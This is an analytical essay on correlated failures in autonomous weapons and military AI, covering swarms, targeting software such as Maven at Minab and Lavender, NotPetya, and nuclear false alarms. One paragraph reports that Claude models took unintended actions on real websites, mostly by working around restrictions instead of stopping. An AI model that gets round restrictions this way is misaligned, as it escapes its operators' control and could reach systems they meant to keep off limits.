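People disagree about whether true swarms exist yet. Observer Research Foundation's *A Plague On The Horizon* (2024) credits Israel with the first combat use of one, in May 2021. Two specialists in distributed systems and military modernisation wrote in War on the Rocks that they had seen no evidence of real swarming anywhere. They did not count Chinese light shows or a hundred drones under one operator. Much of the disagreement is about how to define a swarm, and the definition matters mainly for the risk of faulty messages passing between drones. A bad update or a gap in the training data can disable or mislead large numbers of identical drones even if they never communicate with each other.

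### Mass fratricide

Scharre's main worry about shared faults is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. This could happen if something set off the same flaw in every weapon of one type. The cause could be an ordinary software error, unexpected conditions in the environment, a hack, or an enemy who has learned how the weapons react and baits them into attacking friendly forces.

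People are better than programs at resisting false or mistaken orders. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably dismiss it as a ruse, and one who is given the coordinates of their own base as a target will assume a mistake. A program will reject neither order unless someone has thought to write a check for it. The Patriot system could not detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

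Scharre also mentions a milder version, in which weapons stop obeying commands but do not attack anyone. They still make the area unsafe for the army that deployed them.

No army is known to have suffered mass fratricide from autonomous weapons, and it would happen only if several conditions were met together. The flaw must make the weapons attack friendly forces, whereas most software faults would make them crash or miss. The trigger must reach many weapons at about the same time, friendly forces must be within range, and every means of stopping the attack must fail. An accident will seldom meet all these conditions, but an enemy can work towards all of them at once, so hacking and deception are more plausible causes of a very large failure than a random bug.

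### Are large drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

The number of armed drones limits the harm that a shared fault can do, and some writers think this limit is already alarmingly high. The AI researcher Stuart Russell presented *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny drones that hunt people. Kallenborn quotes Russell as saying that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want". Kallenborn also recounted for the Modern War Institute that a fictional manufacturer in the film boasts that $25 million worth of drones can wipe out half a city.

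Kallenborn argued that weapons of mass destruction differ from other weapons because they can kill on a huge scale, their users cannot spare civilians, and they harm by unusual means such as disease or radiation. Drones carry ordinary explosives, so they do not meet the last condition. But a swarm can be as large as its owner can afford, and Kallenborn argued that an armed, fully autonomous swarm cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Swarms do not qualify as weapons of mass destruction if people choose their targets.

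In the 2021 article, Kallenborn estimated that 39,000 armed drones could match the harm done at Nagasaki. The earlier study puts the deaths there at 39,000 to 80,000, so the estimate seems to assume that every drone arrives and kills one person. But Choussat (2026), who shares Kallenborn's alarm, reports that 75% of some types never reach their targets. At that rate an attacker would need 156,000 drones, or fewer if each explosion killed several people. Kallenborn accepts that most swarms will do far less harm than was done at Nagasaki.

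Cost estimates are just as sensitive to their assumptions. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) discusses Anthony Aguirre's calculation that causing 100,000 casualties with drones would cost $40 million. Aguirre assumes that drones cost $100 each and half succeed, so the attack needs 200,000 drones at a cost of $20 million, which he doubles to cover delivery. But Choussat puts a simple attack drone in today's wars at about $500 and a guidance module at another $500. If each drone costs $1,000 and only a quarter succeed, the same calculation gives $800 million. The paper also cites estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. Drones are therefore not a cheap means of mass killing, though their parts are far easier to buy than uranium.

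Maas and colleagues concluded that such swarms could in principle cause mass casualties in cities but were unlikely to kill a million people in the near future. They based this partly on limited production, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast badly out of date. Defences are a better reason for doubt, since jammers, guns and nets stop many drones today. Choussat answers that jamming does little against a drone that needs no radio link and that nets cannot cover a whole city. Nobody has tested either claim at anything like this scale.

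The claim that swarms cannot spare civilians has held up only in part. Kallenborn cited a 2012 prediction by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that machines might manage some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Drones that can pick out a type of object they have learned to recognise appeared about 14 years later. But finding a propane tank is much easier than telling a farmer with a rifle from a soldier, and Kallenborn's concern still applies to the harder task. Kallenborn more or less grants that this concern is about present software. It might not apply to better software or to a swarm that attacks warships on the open sea.

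Most of this debate is about deliberate massacre, in which the drones do what their owner wants. A swarm built for lawful use would kill on this scale only by mistake. Kallenborn points out that even a 0.1% chance of hitting the wrong target adds up across thousands of drones. If 39,000 drones made errors independently, an average of 39 would hit the wrong target, which would be terrible but far less deadly than Nagasaki. Accidental harm on Nagasaki's scale would require a shared fault that sent nearly all the drones against civilians while a city was within reach. The risk of a lawful swarm becoming a weapon of mass destruction by accident therefore depends much more on how correlated its errors are than on how frequent they are.

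### Different software in different drones

An obvious remedy is to stop using identical copies. Variety helped in July 2024, when computers running Linux or macOS kept working. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, they did not use the faulty file.

Suppose the army divides its 1,000 drones into four groups of 250, writes separate software for each, and faces a 1% chance of a fault in each group. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least some drones fail rises from 1% with shared software to about 4%. But one fault now reaches at most 250 drones, and the chance that all 1,000 fail drops to one in 100 million. The average number of drones that fail stays at ten. Accepting smaller but more frequent catastrophes to make the largest one much rarer is usually a good trade.

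The benefit depends on the failures being independent, and software engineers have known for 40 years that independence is hard to achieve. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on 1% of inputs, two or more will fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs.

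*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. The engineer Ganssle recounts that programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million tests. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that several failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected by chance. The result was strong enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

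A natural explanation is that some inputs are hard, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. If only a tenth of each version's failures fall on such shared inputs, a vote among three versions fails on about 0.12% of inputs. That is about an eighth of the failure rate of a single version, but four times the rate expected if the versions failed independently.

The experiment covered only one programming problem, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to it. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating it. Even if the critics were right about the experiment, they would still need evidence that separately written versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical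 Software Reliability* that no experiment can supply this evidence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that small changes in how the teams work are unlikely to do much to reduce shared failures.

Cost used to be the other obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models now write programs so cheaply that people have begun to experiment with many versions again, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But the models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. One Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one set, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The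 researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

More accurate models also had more correlated errors, perhaps because the questions they still miss are the hard ones. This is a problem for an army, which will want accurate software in every drone. The study tested language models on questions, so its percentages do not apply to drones that recognise vehicles. But it suggests that buying software from two suppliers is a poor way to ensure independent errors. Using different sensors may work better than using different programmers, because fog that obscures a camera's view may not affect radar.

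### Staged updates and automatic halts

CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, starting with a small test group and checking the results before each wider release. This would very probably have contained the July failure, because the machines crashed soon after the file arrived. It would not have caught the miscount in February, which had no visible effect until a later rule exposed it.

Many faults in weapons could stay hidden until particular conditions arise. If those conditions occur on one mission in 100, the test group needs about 300 missions to have a 95% chance of encountering the fault. Sending more drones on each mission does not help if they all meet the same conditions. Releasing updates in stages also delays repairs. If an enemy has found a way into the software, the drones updated last stay open to attack until the fix reaches them.

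An automatic halt limits the damage after something has gone wrong. In the fleet of 1,000 drones, separate faults would cause 30 or more failures less than once in a million missions. A rule that grounds every drone after 30 suspicious attacks would therefore almost never interrupt a fleet without a shared fault, and it could limit a shared fault to about 30 wrong attacks out of a possible 1,000. The rule works only if the attacks come one after another, because if all the drones strike within the same second, the halt comes too late.

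Recognising a suspicious attack is harder. The easy method, comparing each drone with its neighbours and flagging any that behaves differently, fails when every drone has the same fault. The halt therefore needs information from outside the shared software, such as a different sensor, a fixed limit on how many attacks the fleet may make in an hour, or a person who can see what the drones are hitting.

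Stock exchanges use automatic halts, which suspend trading in a share when its price falls too fast. These halts took effect more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. An exchange can stop both buyers and sellers, but as Scharre points out, nobody can call a time-out in a war. An army can halt only its own weapons, and an enemy who learns what triggers the halt will try to trigger it. Commanders will also be tempted to switch the halt off, as an officer did with the Patriot standby rule in Iraq.

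## Software agents in targeting and cyber operations

A program that recommends targets is not limited by payload or flight time, as a drone is. It does harm through whatever weapons an army assigns to its list. A single wrong entry can lead to a missile strike on a crowded building, and an error in the rules for adding entries can put thousands of people on the list. Other software agents can do harm without weapons by disabling the computers that hospitals, ports and banks run on.

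### From data to a strike

The American military's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. According to Democracy Now!, Google pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter opposing the work, and Palantir took over.

A system of this kind works in roughly five steps. First, it collects data. Maven, for example, combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, according to Military Times. Second, it classifies what the data show, either by recognising an object in a picture or by reusing a label that somebody entered in a database years ago. Third, it ranks the candidate targets by their importance to the operation. In Maven, Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly does some of this ranking and drafts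 a legal justification for each strike. Fourth, people review the list and approve or reject each target. Finally, the army assigns a weapon, often one the software has recommended, and a crew launches it.

An error can enter at any of these steps, and someone could catch it at any of them.

| Step | How an error gets in | How someone could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A record is out of date, or the correction sits in another database | Compare the record with recent pictures and other databases |
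| Classifying | The software misreads a picture or repeats an old label | Have an analyst label the picture without seeing the software's answer |
| Ranking | A false label makes a harmless building look valuable | Hold back high-ranked targets that rest on old evidence |
| Approving | The reviewer trusts the label | Show the reviewer the evidence and its date |
| Assigning a weapon | The coordinates are accurate, but for the wrong building | Look at the site again just before launch |

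Ranking targets by military value does not move database errors down the list, and it can move some of them up. A school wrongly listed as a naval headquarters may rank near the top because of the false label, although a correctly listed school should never rank that high.

Image-recognition software also misidentifies objects. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models are probably better. But misreading an image is only one way to select a wrong target, and it is not what officials say happened at Minab.

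### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The fullest account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

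The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. A wall separating it from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite pictures. By 2018, commercial pictures showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website, but the main American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

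One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Later reviews of the building did not correct the database either, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures from 2018. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

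The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier wars, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. The New Indian Express reports that planners had days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had about four minutes per target.

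Human reviewers then checked the site, and confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people would have reviewed the targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have requested a computer-vision check for changes between satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

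The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians. The team at Central Command, which conducted the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory. Officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

Having many reviewers gave little protection because they all relied on the same outdated record. Like the failure of the Fukushima generators, this was a common-cause failure.

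The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The first missile struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first explosion.

Counts of the dead differ. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Iran's foreign minister gave a figure above 175, according to *Tehran accuses US of 'calculated' assault on school*, while Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The UN mission's figure is at least 156. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, identified victims by name and grouped them into families. By October it had recorded at least 157 dead, including people at an adjacent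 pharmacy, and 95 wounded. Its count is probably the best, because matching names to families helps prevent double counting. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN mission*, in The Times of Israel, quotes the mission as saying that the failure to update the databases and confirm that the building was military "went beyond mere negligence". The mission also cited civil society organisations that thought outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The mission is not a court, and its standard of proof is lower than that for a criminal conviction. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

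Unlike the UN, the Pentagon has not published a finding. By June, American officials had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. The internal report was nearly complete by the autumn, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections. Several news organisations separately reported the outdated record, so that claim is well supported. The claims about how staff used Maven depend much more heavily on anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

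### Whether Maven failed

No public evidence shows that software chose the school by itself. The site's military classification was years old, staff entered the site into Maven, and people approved the strike. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. Palantir denied responsibility for the data fed into Maven and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and said nothing indicated that its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but nothing made public so far contradicts its statement.

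Maven did contribute, however. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Maven flagged nothing. It also let staff prepare a very long target list quickly, which left them less time for each target. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently feasible and would have been useful in February.

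Whether the software failed ethically at Minab depends on whether Maven had a duty to flag the old record. If Palantir is right about its responsibilities, Maven did everything its makers had promised. The larger system of databases, software and reviewers clearly failed to check the target as the law requires. The AI Incident Database lists the strike as *Incident 1492* but describes the targeting system only as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated.

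A military can make the same mistake without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such strikes still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target with colleagues, but the attack went ahead.

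Minab is therefore best understood as a human and institutional failure that software sped up. It is poor evidence of how often targeting software misidentifies buildings, but it leaves little doubt that one wrong entry on a target list can kill more than 150 people.

### Lavender and the length of the list

A wrong rule can do more damage than a wrong entry, because a program applies the rule to every name it examines. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns the Israeli program Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'* (2024), which drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers and was published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call.

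According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The score was based on signs such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war, the program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that the program was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved it for wide use.

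Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The sample makes that figure uncertain. If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6.6% to 13.4%, which would mean between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong entries. These are people whom the program wrongly marked, not people killed. The number of wrong attacks also depends on the people who review the list:

wrong attacks = L × e × (1 − c) × a

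Here L is the length of the list, e is the share of entries that are wrong, c is the share of wrong entries that reviewers catch, and a is the share of the remaining wrong entries that the army attacks. If the army attacks a tenth of the wrong entries that reviewers miss, it makes 370 wrong attacks when reviewers catch none and 37 when they catch 90%.

The officers' account suggests that c was low. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had few or no women in their ranks. This check would not catch a man marked by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. At ten minutes per name, it would take more than two working years.

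Many of the reported mistakes also had a pattern. The program sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants. It also marked people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. A rule that mistakes one police officer for a militant is likely to misidentify many other officers. These mistakes often killed more than one person, because the army frequently bombed suspects at home. Two officers said that in the early weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked.

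The Israeli military disputes most of this. It denies using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It says that the Lavender database is not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement is largely about c. Analysts could catch most of the 3,700 errors if they examine each target independently, but few if they check only the person's sex. The military has not published records that would settle this. The officers' accounts are detailed and agree with one another, but they come from six anonymous people.

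Targeting software can have a lower error rate than human analysts and still produce more wrong targets, because it produces many more targets overall. Its supporters argue that analysts make mistakes too and that the fair comparison is between error rates, which is reasonable for a single decision. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a new system had produced 100 a day. If, hypothetically, the analysts were wrong 20% of the time and the system 5%, the analysts would produce ten wrong targets in a year and the system would produce ten in two days.

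Long lists also make it very hard to avoid every mistake, even with extremely good intelligence. If an army strikes 1,000 targets in a day, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. To have a 95% chance of no wrong targets, the army would need an error rate of about 1 in 19,500.

### Why people approve wrong targets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgement or another person's. French treats it as a serious danger in *War and Technology*, a chapter on data-driven systems in military decisions, and quotes older work on pilots by the engineer Mary Cummings. In a flight-planning study that Cummings described, 40% of pilots who received a computer's solution did little or no reasoning of their own when the problem was uncertain. They deferred to wrong recommendations even though they had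 tools for exploring alternatives.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment that came closer to targeting. Participants played a drone operator and saw a quick series of pictures, each marked by a symbol as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

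The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answer 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, no better than chance. Before participants began, the researchers showed them pictures of civilian victims, including children, to make the stakes feel real.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for trained officers. Its participants were not soldiers, no lives were at stake, and they had only a fading memory of the picture, whereas an analyst can look at it again. But an officer with 20 seconds for each name does not have much more information than they did, and a real targeting system is usually right, which makes its advice harder to reject.

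Knowing more about AI may reduce automation bias, though a little knowledge may not. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives thousands of staff a short course on new software may therefore leave them with the level of knowledge at which automation bias is strongest.

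The behavior officials describe at Minab is a slightly different form of automation bias. People in the experiments accepted wrong advice, whereas staff at Central Command reportedly treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. This may be harder to correct, because there is no recommendation on the screen to question. A simple remedy is to have the software display which checks it has run and how old its evidence is.

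French also describes how an American colonel, Michael Campbell, resisted strong pressure to fire in Somalia in 1992. Campbell had orders to destroy three tanks on the edge of a poor neighbourhood. When the turrets swung towards the Americans, his subordinates urgently asked to shoot, but something seemed wrong to him and he refused. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. They had been playing in the tanks, which the enemy had abandoned overnight. French asks how much harder it would have been to hold back if a targeting system had firmly identified the tanks as urgent targets. Campbell could at least see the turrets move, whereas a reviewer with a list of coordinates usually has nothing comparable to look at.

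### NotPetya and software that spreads by itself

A software agent that attacks computers directly can spread far beyond its first victims. The most destructive example so far is NotPetya, which the American and British governments say Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Russia denies responsibility. Andy Greenberg reconstructed the attack in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018).

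The attackers had broken into the servers of a small Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a popular accounting program, and they used the program's updates to deliver NotPetya. Once inside a network, the malware collected passwords from each computer's memory and used them to log in to others. It also used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency to break into Windows machines that lacked a recent security fix. It then scrambled each machine's data and displayed a ransom demand, which was a sham because paying could not restore the data.

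The program needed no further instructions, and nobody chose its victims one by one. It brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It hit hospitals, power companies, airports and banks in Ukraine, then spread through the internal networks of foreign companies that did business there. The shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's sea freight, had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The American drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The program even reached Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

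NotPetya was apparently meant to hurt Ukraine, and the attackers are very unlikely to have intended the damage to a Russian state company. Some security researchers think they also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, in which case much of the foreign damage was intended. Either way, the attackers could not steer or recall the program once they had released it. An attack that cannot be confined to military targets violates the rule of distinction wherever the law of war applies, so NotPetya was an ethical failure even though the code worked as written.

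A drone with eight missiles can make only eight attacks, but a program that copies itself has no such limit. Each computer that NotPetya infected became a new source of attacks, so its spread was limited only by the number of vulnerable machines within reach and the time before defenders disconnected their networks. The damage was mostly financial, and no public count attributes deaths to it. However, an attack that shut down hospitals or power for longer could kill large numbers of people.

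Designers can build tighter limits into such code. Stuxnet, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and was discovered in 2010, infected around 100,000 computers, but its designers built it to sabotage only machinery with a particular configuration and to stop spreading after a set date in 2012. It still spread beyond its target, but these limits made most of the unintended infections fairly harmless, whereas NotPetya destroyed data almost wherever it ran.

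Both programs followed fixed instructions, while newer software agents work out their own steps towards a goal. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but an agent that did the same in a military network could reach systems its operators meant to keep off limits. Cutting the network connection to those systems would be safer than instructing the agent to avoid them.

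## How a machine's mistake can widen a war

A mistaken attack can lead to far more deaths than it causes directly if the country it hits retaliates. A false warning of an attack can provoke the same response before anyone has died. Such retaliation is the most plausible way for one failure to kill millions of people. Maas and colleagues doubted that drone swarms would kill a million people in the near future, but thought the use of AI in or around nuclear weapons was much more likely to cause a catastrophe of that size.

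### From an error to a wider war

Suppose an autonomous patrol boat mistakes a neighbouring country's coastguard cutter for a hostile vessel and sinks it. For this to grow into a war, the neighbour must first believe that the sinking was deliberate or that the country that owns the boat could have prevented it. The neighbour must then respond with force rather than a protest or a demand for compensation. Finally, the country that owns the boat must treat that response as new aggression and retaliate, which is quite likely if its leaders believe they did nothing to provoke it.

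A false warning widens a war in fewer steps. The country whose computers made the mistake also strikes first, and its opponent, knowing it launched nothing, sees an unprovoked attack.

A mistaken attack often does not lead to a wider war. After American bombs destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China's government did not accept that the bombing was an accident, but it did not respond with force.

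The risk of escalation can matter even when war is unlikely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two rivals have one serious mistaken attack between them every two years, and each attack kills ten people. The side attacked takes half of these attacks as deliberate and responds to a fifth of those with force. A fifth of these responses lead to a war that kills 100,000 people. On average, the mistaken attacks directly kill five people a year, while the 1% annual chance of war adds 1,000 expected deaths a year.

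These probabilities also tend to rise together. In this example, 2% of mistakes lead to war in calm times. If a crisis raises the three probabilities to 90%, 60% and 50%, 27% of mistakes do. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s thought they faced something like such a crisis. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, the KGB's main objective from 1981 was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. In 1983 senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use a NATO exercise as cover for one. If an American weapon had attacked Soviet forces by mistake that autumn, few people in Moscow would have believed it was an accident.

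### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the episode to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). A simulated attack used for testing had got into the live display. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

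According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off by then, along with the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. In a more frightening version, from the headline of a later National Security Archive collection, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown had an obvious reason to reassure the president, so the shorter time is not settled. No one fully established the cause either. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of tests that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

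The next failures came from a computer circuit worth 46 cents. To check its lines to other command posts, NORAD continuously sent them messages with the number of attacking missiles set to zero. The circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, and the count quickly jumped to 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the command took less than two minutes to order its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The alert lasted about half an hour. Three days later the same fault sent the crews to their aircraft again, although engineers had changed the program to catch it.

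In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) gave three reasons why officers disbelieved the displays. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's screens showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

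Officers had little time to work this out, because a land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine could take much less. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recounted that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June a little better, because the faulty circuit in June was producing twos.

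Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, concluded that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both can be right, because American officers were never close to launching missiles, but they did start bombers' engines and send aircraft into the air, which the Soviet Union might have noticed. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. An official declined to rule it out and hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

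### Petrov's alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow received a report that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), high clouds over a missile base in Montana had probably reflected sunlight into the sensors of a Soviet satellite, which registered the glare as rocket exhaust. Ground radars could give Soviet leaders about 15 minutes of warning, and the new satellites were meant to extend that to about 30.

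The officer in command, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably too strong. Several levels of command stood above his bunker, and Soviet forces at the time planned to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, not on a satellite warning alone. If Petrov had confirmed the attack and everyone above him had agreed, the most likely result would have been an order for Soviet forces to prepare to retaliate. That would still have been dangerous, because the Americans might have detected the preparations and raised their own alert.

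Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was a good guess about American strategy, which would not have helped in 1979 and 1980, when the displays showed hundreds of missiles. Checking a sensor that did not depend on the faulty part worked in every case. In June 1980 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made this a rule, telling commands not to move forces on computer-generated warnings alone, according to a document released by the National Security Archive.

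### Why the record looks safer than it is

Historians can study only the false alarms that somebody caught, because one that started a nuclear war would have left few records and few people to study them. The record would therefore show no accidental nuclear war whether the safeguards were excellent or merely lucky. The surviving records also have gaps. Before June 1980, NORAD did not count how often its own computers produced false data, though its spokesmen thought it happened two or three times a year. The public did not learn of a false alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012.

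The available figures are only weak evidence that a mistaken warning was unlikely to lead to a launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, command posts held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America, and none led to a launch. If something has not failed in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 2%. With about 98 such conferences a year, that rate would still allow two failures a year. Nobody thinks the true rate was close to that, but this confidence comes from knowing how the system worked rather than from the absence of launches. A wrong judgement at this stage would only have brought in more senior officers, and no alarm ever reached the final conference, which includes the president.

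### The flash crash of 2010

The officers of 1979 had minutes to respond because missiles take that long to fly, but automated systems that react to each other can leave people with only seconds. The best-documented example comes from the stock market.

On 6 May 2010 an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future value of large American shares. It used a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs were trading rapidly too, and whenever they traded more, the selling program sold more. Suppose that each contract it sold prompted other programs to trade k more contracts. Its sales would then grow from minute to minute whenever

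0.09 × (1 + k) > 1

which means whenever k is greater than about 10. No program has to malfunction for this to happen.

The program began selling at 2:32 in the afternoon and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the contract's price stabilised and then began to recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. The short pause was enough for buyers to return, without anyone having to find the cause or switch the program off.

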